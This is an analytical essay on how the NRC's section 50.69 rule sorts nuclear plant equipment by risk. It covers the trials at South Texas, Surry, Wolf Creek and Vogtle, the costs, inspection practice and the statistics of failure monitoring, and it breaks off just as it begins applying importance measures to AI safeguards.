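The NRC staff objected that a very rare rupture could rank as low even if it was certain to damage the core. When they audited plant data, they found flood areas with a CCDP above 10⁻³ that the method would rate low. They were also concerned that once a pipe was in RISC-3, an owner could repair it with non-metallic materials or lower-quality parts with unknown failure rates, which would undermine the frequency estimate behind the low rating. The staff asked EPRI either to justify its treatment of high-consequence parts or to set minimum repair standards for them.

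EPRI's reply, in EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025), argued that a high consequence is not the same as a high risk. It cited earlier methods for choosing pipe inspections, which the NRC had approved and which also used break frequencies, and said that data on real pipe failures up to 2020 supported the estimates. But it dropped the sliding scale and added a limit on consequences. In the revised method, a part is significant if any of these figures is exceeded:

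| Measure | Core damage | Large early release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution to yearly frequency | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Conditional probability after a break | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |

The new CCDP limit is a hundred times looser than the old one. NRC staff related it to defense in depth. A typical train of equipment is unavailable about once in 100 demands, so a CCDP of 10⁻² corresponds to having one train left after the break, and 10⁻⁴ to having two independent trains.

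The CCDP limit also restricts how much poor treatment can raise CDF. If poor treatment raises a pipe's break frequency by 10⁻⁴ a year, CDF rises by 10⁻⁴ × CCDP, which is at most 10⁻⁸ a year for a pipe rated low under the old limit and 10⁻⁶ a year under the new one. The contribution limit does less to prevent this increase because it uses the break frequency from before the change in treatment.

The increases also add up across pipes. A pipe that contributes just under 10⁻⁶ a year adds almost 2 × 10⁻⁶ when its break frequency triples, so five such pipes would account for nearly all of the permitted increase of 10⁻⁵. EPRI kept the sensitivity study with a factor of 3 and requires owners to send any segment that exceeds the limits to the expert panel as potentially significant.

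The NRC approved the method in July 2025, but its staff judged that the looser CCDP limit, on its own, made the method less conservative. They accepted the fixed limits only in combination with the ten criteria that list equipment by type, such as tanks that supply emergency cooling water.

The numerical limits may therefore decide very few cases. In the audit, the staff found no part that they would have added to the significant group, but they found one example in an earlier inspection programme at the Palisades plant, where welds in the main steam pipes contributed more than 10⁻⁶ a year.

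The audit found that the original criteria in the lists gave low ratings to many parts in high-risk flood zones that the Arkansas method rated significant. A pipe in such a zone may have only a minor function, but if it breaks, the water can disable both trains of a nearby safety system. EPRI rewrote two of the criteria to require owners to consider flooding and spray.

The ten criteria come from experience with existing American plants, and the NRC limited its approval accordingly. An owner or applicant whose plant was licensed after 2018 has to show that its design is similar enough to theirs, and may have to justify the numerical limits again or propose others.

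## Trial applications at South Texas, the pilot plants and Vogtle

Most of the early practical evidence for the sorting method comes from four American plants that volunteered to try it. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, started its trial in 1995 and has published the most complete figures. Surry in Virginia and Wolf Creek in Kansas tried the industry guideline on a few systems. Vogtle in Georgia was the first plant to receive a license amendment under section 50.69.

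### Graded quality assurance at South Texas

South Texas began with quality assurance alone. Houston Lighting and Power, the plant's owner at the time, proposed keeping every safety-related label but varying the quality controls with each item's importance. Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director for operations, presented the staff's evaluation to the Commission in *Graded Quality Assurance/Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan for the South Texas Project*. By then the plant had sorted three systems: radiation monitoring, essential cooling water and the diesel generators.

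The plant used more categories than the later rule and matched them to three sets of controls. FULL was the existing nuclear programme, BASIC was a reduced version of it, and TARGETED applied parts of either one to important equipment that was not classified as safety-related.

| Significance | Safety-related equipment | Other equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | FULL | TARGETED |
| Medium, very reliable, but its loss would raise risk a lot | FULL for the critical attributes, BASIC for the rest | TARGETED |
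| Other medium | BASIC | TARGETED |
| Low, or no risk significance | BASIC | Ordinary plant procedures |

TARGETED covered only future work on equipment that the plant had already bought and installed.

A working group collected each component's design basis, failure history, role in the emergency procedures and PRA ranking, and recommended a category. An expert panel of senior managers then accepted or changed the recommendation. The analysts also recalculated the rankings under other assumptions. In one recalculation, they assumed that identical components in several systems all became less available by the same amount. NEI left this check out of its later list of recalculations, although it bears on defects shared across systems.

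The 1997 trial produced no figure for the change in risk. The NRC staff thought nobody could realistically estimate it, and they accepted the owner's argument that closer monitoring would more than compensate for the reduced controls. In slides for a later meeting with the plant, NRC staff acknowledged that the programme could make some low- and medium-significance equipment less reliable.

### The 2001 exemption

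The quality assurance programme saved little while the other special treatment requirements stayed in force, so in July 1999 the plant's operator, now the STP Nuclear Operating Company (STPNOC), asked for exemptions from those as well. The NRC staff initially hesitated because they found it very difficult to approve the sorting without knowing how STPNOC would treat the exempted equipment. They suggested evidence that might help. For example, STPNOC could show that redundant items without environmental qualification were in separate places, so that one burst of steam would not reach them all.

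The NRC staff's draft evaluation of November 2000 left a list of open items, which the staff and STP Nuclear Operating Company (STPNOC) discussed in April 2001, according to NRC's *Summary of April 4-5, 2001, Meeting with STP Nuclear Operating Company* (2001). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended approval in its letter *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001). According to the letter, STPNOC had sorted 29 systems, and the safety systems of the two reactors contained about 44,000 components. The company had moved 372 items that lacked the safety-related label up to RISC-2. Stephen Rosen, who had served on the plant's expert panel, took no part in the committee's deliberations.

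EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2006), a guide to treating equipment after it has been classified, reports that South Texas rated 76 percent of its safety-related items low in significance and 24 percent significant. The plant also raised about 1 percent of its other items to significant. If these shares also held in 2001, the plant moved roughly 30,000 components into RISC-3.

Only about 2,400 components, or 6 percent of the safety-related items, had a ranking based on PRA importance measures. The expert panel analyzed and classified the other 94 percent. So at least 70 of the 76 percentage points came from engineers' answers to a set of questions about each item's functions, not from the F-V and RAW thresholds. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the panel's method was good enough to ensure that the instruments and controls that operators might need in an emergency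 were rated significant.

The panel could also correct uneven rankings from the risk model. The plant's draft replies in NRC's *Transmittal of Meeting Handout Materials for Immediate Placement in the Public Domain* (2001) give an example from the electrical supply. The PRA ranked a few circuit breakers medium and their counterparts in other trains high, because the trains carried different loads and the analysts had modelled them differently. STPNOC had not yet categorized those systems, but expected the process to rate all the breakers high for symmetry.

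In August 2001 the NRC granted most of the requests, which covered much of what section 50.69 would later lift for all owners:

- The NRC considered the company's request for relief from 15 of the 18 quality assurance criteria in Appendix B, and granted it.
- The NRC (2001) lifted the in-service testing requirements for low-significance items in ASME Classes 1, 2 and 3.
- The NRC also lifted in-service inspection for all three classes, but kept the repair and replacement rules for Class 1, as the 2004 rule does.
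- The NRC ended individual leak tests for isolation valves that met certain criteria, and kept the limit on total leakage.

The exemptions also covered defect reports under Part 21, environmental qualification, maintenance monitoring and seismic qualification. STPNOC would treat the exempted equipment according to "commercial practice", with some added commitments in the plant's safety analysis report. The 2004 rule went further than the exemptions in one respect by ending the requirement for certain reports to the NRC about plant events.

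In return, STPNOC promised to upgrade the 372 RISC-2 items to safety-related as far as possible. Section 50.69 does not require this of other owners.

The company had also requested exemptions from four general design criteria, covering quality standards, natural hazards, environmental effects and the testing of electrical systems. The NRC refused because the company's approach already met the criteria.

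The staff were less confident about pipes, and thought the sorting process was too weak to justify ending inspections of parts that hold pressure. STPNOC therefore compared its results with those of a separate risk-ranking method for pipe inspections that the NRC had already approved for the plant's main reactor piping. The results differed once, for pipes in part of the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The exemption process rated these pipes low, while the inspection method rated them medium. The company proposed to use the higher rating wherever the two methods differed, and to run periodic pressure tests on systems rated low.

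### The calculated increase in risk

To estimate the combined effect, STPNOC multiplied the failure rates of low-significance components in the PRA by 10, including their common-cause failure rates. The study took in both the components it had sorted and those that it had not sorted but that the PRA ranked low. STPNOC's *Open Item 3.4* (2001) gives these results:

| Frequency per reactor-year | Original | Factor of 10 | Increase |
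| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core damage | 9.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.16 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ (0.9%) |
| Large early release | 1.374 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.381 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ (0.5%) |
| Late containment failure | 8.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.56 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ (3.4%) |

The increase in CDF is less than a hundredth of 10⁻⁵, an increase the NRC would call small for such a plant. The same factor raised CDF by 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ in the hypothetical plant of the previous section, more than 300 times as much.

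The result also implies a limit on how much the low-significance components contribute to CDF. Every cut set that contains at least one of them becomes at least 10 times as frequent, so together those cut sets can account for no more than about 0.1 percent of the original CDF, a fifth of the F-V cut-off for a single component. Even a hundredfold rise in failure rates would keep the increase in CDF below 10⁻⁵, provided that no cut set contains more than two low-significance failures. Within the model, the conclusion hardly depends on whether the right factor is 3, 5 or 10.

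The larger uncertainty is that the study changed failure rates only for components in the PRA, while most of the equipment that lost its special treatment was not in the PRA and had no importance figure. Analysts often leave a component out of a PRA because its failure would have little effect, so the omission may be harmless. But the study can't confirm that, and the expert panel's judgement is the only evidence for most of the RISC-3 items.

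STPNOC chose the factor of 10 after comparing failure records from three industry databases. Components under commercial treatment had failed about as often as components under special treatment, so the company argued that a tenfold increase was an upper bound. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that those records covered only failures in normal operation. They therefore provide no evidence of how well commercial equipment would work in an accident, which is what the qualification tests had shown. The committee also pointed out that nobody had a model of how special treatment affects failure probabilities, but it still found the application adequate.

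STPNOC calculated the late containment failures in the table to answer one of the staff's open items. The staff had asked how the sorting treated equipment that protects the containment, since equipment such as containment sprays may do little to prevent core damage or an early release. STPNOC defined a late failure as one more than four hours after the molten core breaches the reactor vessel. About 77 percent of these failures came from station blackouts, in which the sprays and fan coolers have no power, so their reliability makes no difference. The recalculation also covered the other 23 percent and gave an increase of 3.4 percent. The NRC had no numerical limit for late failures, so the company compared this increase with those for core damage and early releases and called it very small.

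South Texas was a favourable place to try the method. NRC staff had reviewed its PRA several times since 1989, and the model covered external hazards as well as internal events. An independent contractor hired by the staff judged the model to be good. The plant also has an extra train in some safety systems, which tends to make any single component less important. The committee warned that the application might not be an adequate template for other owners because it depended so much on the particular plant.

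South Texas kept its own sorting method after the NRC adopted 50.69. Bowman (2008) listed the method's criteria in a request to the NRC, *Proposed Amendment to UFSAR Section 13.7 for Assessment of Risk Significance*.

| South Texas ranking | Importance figures |
| --- | --- |
| High | RAW of 100 or more, F-V of 0.01 or more, or F-V of 0.005 or more with a RAW of 2 or more |
| Medium, with FULL controls for critical attributes | F-V below 0.005 and RAW from 10 to 100 |
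| Medium | F-V of 0.005 or more with a RAW below 2, or F-V below 0.005 with a RAW from 2 to 10 |
| Low | F-V below 0.005 and RAW below 2 |

South Texas's high and medium ratings both count as significant, so its cut-off between low and significant for a single component is the same as NEI's. For common-cause events, South Texas was stricter, applying a RAW cut-off of 2 where NEI uses 20. In NEI's example of three valves, the event that disables valves A and B has a RAW of 5.6. South Texas would have rated both valves medium on that basis alone, but the event would not make them significant under NEI's guideline.

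The company asked the NRC to let it use NEI's cut-off of 20. The change needed approval because, as the company acknowledged, it could reduce the number of components rated high or medium. The company's procedures also required it to repeat the factor-of-10 study at periodic updates of the PRA, so a later sorting with looser criteria would be tested the same way.

### The pilots at Surry and Wolf Creek

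EPRI compared South Texas with preliminary results from Surry and Wolf Creek. Active equipment has to move or change state to do its job, while passive equipment only has to stay intact.

| Plant and system | Safety-related items rated low | Other items raised to significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Texas, reactor coolant | 34% | 14% |
| South Texas, auxiliary feedwater | 68% | 6% |
| South Texas, residual heat removal | 64% | 20% |
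| Surry, charging system, active | 80% | 18% |
| Surry, charging system, passive | 74% | 7% |
| Wolf Creek, control building ventilation, active | 64% | 20% |
| Wolf Creek, control building ventilation, passive | 100% | 0% |

The Wolf Creek figures for active equipment are identical to those for residual heat removal at South Texas, which may be a copying error. EPRI's charts show how many components each plant sorted in each system, but EPRI published no risk calculations with these results.

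Results vary widely by system. In the containment spray systems at South Texas and Wolf Creek, the panels rated 98 to 100 percent of the safety-related items low and raised none of the other items to significant. In residual heat removal, South Texas kept more than a third of the safety-related items as significant and raised a fifth of the others. Owners choose which systems to sort, and South Texas had planned its quality assurance work in order of expected savings. An owner who sorted only systems like containment spray would get nearly all of the relief and none of the added attention to overlooked equipment that supporters of the method cite as its safety benefit.

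EPRI argued that similar results at different plants suggested that the panels had sorted the equipment properly. The agreement is good for containment spray but weaker for the charging system, which keeps the reactor supplied with water at high pressure. The share of the charging system's safety-related items classed as significant ranged from 8 to 22 percent, and Surry's separate figures imply that the 22 percent is Surry's. Two panels can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if they share assumptions. EPRI treated all three plants as users of the NEI guideline, but South Texas had its own method, so the comparison doesn't test whether two panels would apply the same procedure in the same way.

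Trials of ASME's method for passive equipment such as pipes and tanks rated almost everything significant, but the preliminary results from Surry and Wolf Creek show the opposite. EPRI did not explain how the two plants rated these parts, so their figures are poor evidence of what later owners could expect.

The people who supplied the results also had a stake in the method. The chairman of EPRI's steering committee for the guide came from Dominion, which owns Surry. The vice chairman came from South Texas, and another member came from Wolf Creek.

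The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group sponsored the Wolf Creek pilot. The pilot report appeared in July 2006, a year after NEI published the guideline, so it came too late to shape that edition, though EPRI credited the pilots with testing the guideline's principles. The NRC finished evaluating the report in March 2009, according to its October 2016 status update, *Revise Regulatory Guide 1.201*.

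### Vogtle and the changes to NRC guidance

South Texas had shown that a plant could get relief through exemptions. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, written for the 2004 rule, called the South Texas review a "proof-of-concept". The agency considered using exemptions for other plants too, and thought they would probably be more efficient than a rule if only a few owners were interested. It wrote a rule because it expected wider interest.

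Southern Nuclear, Vogtle's operator, tested the application process that the rule had created. In December 2010 it told the NRC that it intended to apply for both reactors then operating, and asked for pilot status and a waiver of the review fees. The NRC granted the waiver in June 2011. Southern Nuclear applied in August 2012, and the NRC issued the license amendment in December 2014.

The amendment allowed Southern Nuclear to use the rule and added conditions to the license. The NRC approved the method for sorting components, so approval did not depend on a completed list of them. In its account of the pilot, the NRC did not report the share of components in each class or the change in CDF and LERF. Vogtle therefore shows that an owner could satisfy the reviewers, but it adds no data to the South Texas figures on how much equipment the method reclassifies or how that affects risk.

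The trials changed NRC guidance. In the 1990s the staff wrote their first general guides on using PRA in licensing while they reviewed the South Texas quality assurance proposal, and Callan expected the findings to guide reviews of similar proposals. At Vogtle, the staff accepted the modified method for rating pipes and tanks that later applicants have used. They revised their inspection procedure for 50.69 twice, first after comments from NEI and one owner in 2011, and then during the Vogtle review to reflect Southern Nuclear's plans for treating its equipment. As the Commission had planned when it adopted the rule, the procedure has inspectors focus mainly on the sorting itself and on RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment, and look closely at RISC-3 items only if performance is getting worse.

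The staff had also planned to use the lessons from Vogtle to revise Regulatory Guide 1.201. By October 2016, almost twelve years after the rule appeared, no other owner had applied. The staff concluded that they could update the guide but that leaving it unchanged raised no safety concern, and they did not recommend a revision.

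## Operating experience, inspections and costs since adoption

In October 2016, Vogtle was still the only plant that had applied under section 50.69. Most of the American fleet has since followed, so misclassified equipment, or more frequent failures of equipment under the relaxed requirements, would now affect dozens of reactors.

### How many reactors have approval

The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2025 counts 73 applications since 2014, one per reactor. The staff had approved 67 and were reviewing the other six. The United States has about 95 power reactors, so roughly 70% hold approval. At most two of the 73 applications were for Vogtle, so at least 71 came in the nine years after October 2016.

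These figures don't show how much equipment the owners have sorted. The NRC approves only the method, and owners don't have to send it a list of components with their new classes. Any of the 67 reactors may have 30 sorted systems or none. South Texas had sorted 29 systems by 2001, and an industry cost estimate from the same period assumed 12.

In its 2004 regulatory analysis, the NRC assumed it would receive four applications, one a year, and spend 400 staff hours reviewing each. But nobody applied for almost eight years.

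The same analysis suggests why owners waited. They first had to pay for a PRA that reflected the current plant and met a quality standard. They also couldn't know how much they would save until they had sorted equipment, changed its treatment and bought replacements. Only South Texas had done that. The NRC thought the most likely applicants were owners who had already paid for a good PRA and wanted more uses for it.

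Later numbers fit that explanation. By September 2025 owners had filed 71 applications, again counted by reactor, for a separate programme that lets them keep equipment out of service for up to 30 days if a real-time risk calculation supports it. The two programmes depend on similar models and have received almost the same number of applications. Many plants probably built or upgraded one PRA and used it for both, though the NRC doesn't say how many reactors appear in both counts.

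NEI's *Industry Coordination of 10 CFR 50.69 Implementation Plans* announces a joint industry effort under Efficiency Bulletin 17-16. The bulletin's number suggests that it dates from 2017, when applications were starting to arrive. The document does not explain the earlier delay.

### Costs and savings

Nearly all the cost figures come from companies that stood to gain from the rule. The NRC asked for cost data in 2000 and received none, and it received no new data when it requested comments on the proposed rule in 2003. It relied mainly on estimates from the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of companies that own Westinghouse-designed reactors.

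| Westinghouse Owners Group estimate | One reactor | Two identical reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of sorting 12 systems, over three years | $2.4 million | $3.3 million |
| Savings per year | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Time to recover the cost | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Net present value, license to 2020 | $6.8 million | $14.8 million |
| Net present value, license renewed to 2040 | $11.2 million | $23.4 million |

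The analysis estimated that all 48 Westinghouse plants together could gain more than $500 million. Reaching that total would require every plant to adopt the rule and, judging by the figures for one reactor, to renew its license. Without renewal, the total would be about $326 million, or $6.8 million per plant.

Sorting components is probably the smaller part of the cost. Based on the pilot plants, the NRC staff estimated that three people would spend two weeks preparing each system and then meet a five-member panel for three days. That is 54 person-days per system, or about 650 for 12 systems. At an assumed $1,000 per person-day, the labour would cost $650,000, roughly a quarter of the estimate for one reactor. The rest of the estimate has to cover the PRA, the license application, new procedures and specifications, training and monitoring.

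South Texas is the only plant in the analysis that had already saved money. In 1999 its operator predicted that the exemptions would save several million dollars a year across its two reactors. The NRC treated this as an upper bound, because the plant has an extra train in its safety systems and a long list of safety-related equipment. By April 2002 the operator reported that reducing preventive maintenance on low-significance equipment had saved $300,000 in labour and $60,000 in parts.

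If all of that came after the exemptions of August 2001, the two reactors together saved about $540,000 a year. That is a quarter of what the Westinghouse owners predicted for a two-reactor site, and at that rate a site that cost $3.3 million to convert would need about six years to recover the money. But eight months is a short record, and the figure leaves out savings from cheaper replacement equipment and shorter outages.

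The savings on purchases look large. South Texas received a quote of $34,000 for two safety-related flow guides for a valve, and identical commercial ones cost $842. The difference would have paid only for evidence and paperwork.

Dominion gave the NRC prices for nine kinds of part at its Surry plant. The middle column of the table shows what it cost to buy a commercial part and qualify it for safety-related use, a practice called dedication.

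| Part at Surry | Bought as safety-related | Commercial part, dedicated | Ordinary commercial part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate valve, 3 inches | $7,000 | $800 | $130 |
| Check valve | $3,200 | $1,000 | $320 |
| Butterfly valve, 36 inches | $36,000 | $13,000 | $9,500 |
| Operator for a large valve | $70,000 | $23,000 | $18,000 |
| All nine parts, one of each | $205,700 | $67,800 | $47,610 |

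Commercial parts cost 77 percent less than safety-related parts. But Surry already dedicated most of its parts, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns, which show a saving of 30 percent, or about $2,200 per part. Dominion estimated that 50.69 would add $50 to $100 per part in new costs. On these averages, an owner who already dedicates parts would have to replace about 1,100 of them to recover $2.4 million from purchases alone, while an owner who had been paying the full safety-related price would have to replace fewer than 140.

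One of the South Texas examples has a similar problem. The plant claimed lifetime savings of $900,000 from buying 45 flow switches at $1,200 instead of $9,000 each, but only 18 of them were in safety-related uses. Unless the plant would otherwise have bought the $9,000 switches for all 45 uses, the exemption saved it about $140,000 each time the switches were replaced, not $351,000.

Reduced labour may therefore save more than cheaper parts, as the early South Texas figures suggest. The labour savings come from doing less maintenance and testing, which could also affect the equipment's reliability.

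### What inspectors look for

After the NRC approves an owner's method, it checks how the owner uses it mainly through an inspection under *Inspection Procedure 37060* (2021), in force since January 2022. A team of four spends about 280 hours on the full inspection. About 155 hours go to the sorting and treatment of three to five systems, 90 to the owner's written procedures, 30 to its later feedback and 5 to its corrective action records.

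The NRC tells inspectors to look for several kinds of error:

- **Wrong classification.** Different parts of one component can have different classes. If a normally closed valve matters only because it stays closed, its body may be significant while its motor is not. Inspectors check that the owner rated these functions separately and covered whole systems.
- **Weak records.** The owner must document the basis for each class and keep the risk sensitivity study up to date as it adds systems.
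- **Poor treatment of RISC-3 equipment.** Inspectors check that valves are in the right position and that the owner has scheduled repairs for corrosion, cracks, missing fasteners and damaged insulation.
- **Mixed stock.** If a part can serve in either RISC-1 or RISC-3, the owner must store the two grades separately, so that nobody installs the cheaper one in a RISC-1 position.

Inspectors and owners may also disagree about how the expert panel should settle disputed ratings. NEI's guideline allows a simple majority to decide, but the NRC tells its inspectors that an item should be rated significant if the panel can't agree on it.

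Inspectors reviewing RISC-3 treatment start with cases where a failure or defect threatened a design function and ask whether the relaxed treatment contributed. If there are none, they choose one to three RISC-3 items in each system, for a total of 3 to 15. South Texas moved roughly 30,000 components into RISC-3. If an owner neglected 5 percent of its RISC-3 items, a random sample of 15 would include at least one neglected item 54 percent of the time, and a sample of 3 would do so 14 percent of the time. Inspectors choose their samples more carefully than this, but they can't check the whole class.

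Inspectors normally don't inspect feedback until the second refueling outage after the sorting, which comes three to four years later at most plants. Regional offices don't have to inspect a programme again once they have found it acceptable.

The NRC softened its instructions on RISC-3 treatment while it was writing *Inspection Procedure 37060*. In an earlier draft, inspectors were to confirm that owners applied the relevant codes and standards or met the criteria in the plant's safety analysis. The draft also specified that an owner could not satisfy the rule simply by referring to general industrial practice. An unnamed reviewer objected in the margin that 50.69 did not require codes and standards, and that owners should decide what treatment was needed. In the 2021 version, standards are "one effective means" of treatment, and certain industrial practices alone "may not be sufficient".

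Owners can misjudge which requirements still apply under a related relaxation, ASME's Code Case N-752. It lets them sort Class 2 and 3 components for repair and replacement without using 50.69. Under 50.69, Appendix B no longer applies to RISC-3 equipment, but under the code case it still does, with quality assurance adjusted to risk. According to its 2025 status report, the NRC issued a lessons-learned notice to remind owners that Appendix B still applies, and their later requests improved.

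### What the NRC records as a finding

A count of wrong classifications, weak records and poor treatment across the fleet would be the most direct evidence of how well the method works. In that status report, the NRC covers only applications under 50.69. Published inspection findings would understate the errors because the agency leaves minor ones out of its reports. Under its August 2023 inspection manual, owners already had to correct every violation, but inspectors didn't routinely document minor ones. Under the 2026 edition, inspectors may list an owner's corrective action documents among the papers they reviewed, even when the report omits the violation itself.

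New NRC instructions for deciding whether a performance deficiency is minor took effect on 18 May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, explains them. A performance deficiency is a failure to meet a requirement that the owner could reasonably have foreseen and corrected. The staff stop evaluating a deficiency if it is minor. Otherwise it becomes an inspection finding, which they grade green, white, yellow or red in order of increasing significance.

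The new criteria for systems that limit accidents depend on whether the equipment still worked:

| Effect of the deficiency on the system | Result |
| --- | --- |
| It could still do its job, including the job assumed in the PRA, with no repair, compensatory measure, revised procedure or new analysis | Minor, no finding |
| It could still do its job, but only after one of those steps | Green finding |

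If an owner of the invented plant replaces valve S without recording why the new valve should survive the design earthquake, the gap in the records is probably minor as long as existing documents show that it would. If the owner has to run a new analysis to show it, the deficiency is a green finding. A wrong classification would often be minor too, because moving a valve into RISC-3 does not damage it. Any harm comes later, when the owner tests it less or replaces it with a cheaper part. The new criteria may well make decisions more consistent, as the NRC intends, but they make published findings a poor guide to the mistakes that 50.69 makes possible.

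In May 2025 the NRC also extended its short process for resolving issues of very low safety significance to cases where it is unclear whether an owner has met a requirement. "Reasonable confidence" has no numerical definition, so such cases are likely with RISC-3 equipment, which by definition has low safety significance. Inspectors could close a dispute over a valve's treatment without deciding whether the treatment was good enough.

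The agency is also inspecting less. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that revisions to the routine inspection programme reduce the resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent, and that the Commission wants regional inspectors trained for licensing work as its focus moves away from oversight. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 says the government shutdown in late 2025 left some of that year's inspections incomplete. Procedure 37060 is in a separate appendix to the inspection manual, outside the routine programme, so the 38 percent cut does not necessarily shorten it.

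### Does less assurance mean more failures?

In 2004 the Commission conceded that it was hard to predict how a particular change in treatment would affect reliability, and the NRC's view has hardly changed since. The NRC tells inspectors in Procedure 37060 that it is "difficult to establish a cause and effect" between treatment and reliability. The agency gives this as the reason the rule relies on careful sorting, a sensitivity study with higher failure rates, and feedback instead of a prediction.

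South Texas made the best comparison so far, and found that commercial and specially treated components failed at about the same rate in normal operation. Surry's purchasing records suggest a reason. If owners often meet the safety-related requirement by checking a commercial part, the two groups contain many of the same parts, and the comparison mostly measures the value of the checks.

A before-and-after comparison at plants that use 50.69 would be more direct, but owners relax purchasing, testing and maintenance together, so it could not show which change caused a rise in failures. New purchasing rules also affect a part only when the owner replaces it, and a valve bought under the old rules may stay in service for decades. Equipment at other plants that would be RISC-3 under 50.69 but stays under the old rules may be a poor comparison because it may differ in age and duty.

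Less testing can even make the record look better. Suppose a fault that keeps a standby valve from opening occurs 0.008 times a year on average, and crews discover it only when they test the valve. By the time they find it, the fault has been present for half the test interval on average, so the probability that the valve is faulty when the plant needs it is roughly the fault rate multiplied by half the interval.

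| Interval between tests | Calculation | Probability that the valve fails when needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 0.008 × 0.25 ÷ 2 | 0.001 |
| One year | 0.008 × 1 ÷ 2 | 0.004 |
| Two years | 0.008 × 2 ÷ 2 | 0.008 |

Crews would record about the same number of failures per year in all three cases, because faults appear at the same rate. An owner who counts failures per year would see no change, although the valve is eight times as likely to fail at two-year intervals as at three-month ones. This exceeds the factor of 3 to 5 in NEI's sensitivity study. Failures per test would reveal the increase, so the owner has to track those. (Faults that occur only because the valve moves behave differently, and more frequent testing can cause wear.)

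Most RISC-3 equipment has no assumed failure rate to compare with the data. The NRC asks owners to check whether failure rates are approaching the raised values used in the risk sensitivity study, but that study covers only components that the PRA models. At South Texas, about 6 percent of the safety-related items had a ranking from the PRA. The reviewer of the draft procedure argued that this is harmless for items such as a local gauge or a normally closed three-eighths-inch vent valve, whose failure would not affect risk even during a design basis event. That is probably true of those examples, but applying the argument to other items relies on the panel having recognized every item whose failure does matter.

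### How much monitoring can detect

The small number of expected failures also limits what monitoring can detect. Suppose a plant has 200 similar valves in RISC-3, each with a failure probability of 0.001 per test, and tests each valve four times a year. Over two years, the expected number of failures in 1,600 tests is 1.6, or 4.8 if the valves become three times as likely to fail.

The owner has to choose how many failures should trigger an investigation. Under NEI's rule of more than twice the expected number, the trigger would be four. The table gives the probability of reaching each trigger within the two years, using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

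| Failures that trigger an investigation | Valves unchanged (false alarm) | Twice as likely to fail | Three times | Five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 22% | 62% | 86% | 99% |
| 4 | 8% | 40% | 71% | 96% |
| 5 | 2% | 22% | 52% | 90% |

With a trigger at five failures, the owner rarely investigates without cause but misses a tripling almost half the time. With a trigger at three, the owner catches most triplings but investigates healthy valves in about one review in five. The choice also affects the sensitivity study, because NEI wants the study's factor to match a loss of reliability that monitoring could detect. In this plant, monitoring supports a factor of 5 much better than a factor of 3.

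These figures assume that all 200 valves deteriorate together, but a real change would be more gradual. If the owner has replaced only 20 valves with commercial ones that are three times as likely to fail, the expected number of failures rises from 1.6 to 1.92. The probability of five or more failures is then about 5 percent, barely above the false alarm rate, so the owner would have to count the new valves separately. The expected number of failures among them in two years would be about 0.5, against 0.16 if they were as good as the old ones, so the owner would learn little from that count either.

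About 4,000 tests, with an alarm set at eight failures, would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a tripled failure rate and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A plant with 200 such valves would take five years to run that many tests, and a plant with 20 would take fifty. Five plants with 200 valves each could reach the total in one year by pooling their records. But each owner designs its own RISC-3 treatment, so the pooled records would mix results from good and bad treatment.

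Less reliable equipment is easier to monitor because it needs fewer tests. At a failure probability of 0.01 per test, 400 tests would give the same result as the 4,000.

### Earthquakes and steam

Plant staff would learn little about how components perform in accidents, even from unlimited test data. Opening a valve every three months in a dry, still room tests only whether it opens in those conditions. If a cheaper seal had a 50% chance of failing in hot steam, the 200 valves would still have about 1.6 failures in two years of routine tests.

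For earthquakes, owners use other evidence. Graf, Cappa and colleagues (2024), in *Seismic Assessment Guidelines for Structures, Systems, and Components*, summarize methods that EPRI developed for RISC-3 equipment and updated in 2023. The paper's authors work for EPRI and an engineering consultancy. The main methods for new equipment and design changes are:

- **Earthquake experience.** Similar equipment in fossil fuel power plants and heavy industry has been through strong earthquakes. An engineer shows that the new item belongs to a class with such a record and that its capacity exceeds the shaking expected at its location, then checks its anchorage and whether anything nearby could strike it.
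- **Shake-table data.** California certifies hospital equipment by shaking it, and the results are public.
- **Building standards.** The engineer uses the ordinary standard for essential buildings, but with the plant's own design earthquake, and makes separate checks of relays and contactors, which are electrical switching devices.

The engineer first checks whether a replacement part is identical to the old one. If it is, the method requires no evaluation. Parts that shaking can't affect don't need one either. Rugged parts must meet limits on shaking and design details, and potentially sensitive parts count as new equipment.

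These methods are much better suited to the problem than routine tests, because the evidence comes from real shaking. In practice, they can let an owner establish reasonable confidence from evidence about similar items, where the older rules required a test or analysis of the item itself. The weak point is the judgement that two items are similar, particularly if a manufacturer has changed a component inside a product that looks the same. The NRC has also warned that an owner may find it difficult to meet the seismic design requirements with experience data alone. Graf and colleagues report no failure rates for equipment that owners have accepted this way, and none can exist for the design earthquake at a plant that has not had one.

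## Calculating importance for AI safeguards

An AI developer needs a risk model like the reactor PRA before it can calculate F-V and RAW for its safeguards. Researchers have only recently begun to build such models for AI, and the most developed ones cover cyberattacks.

### What an AI risk model contains

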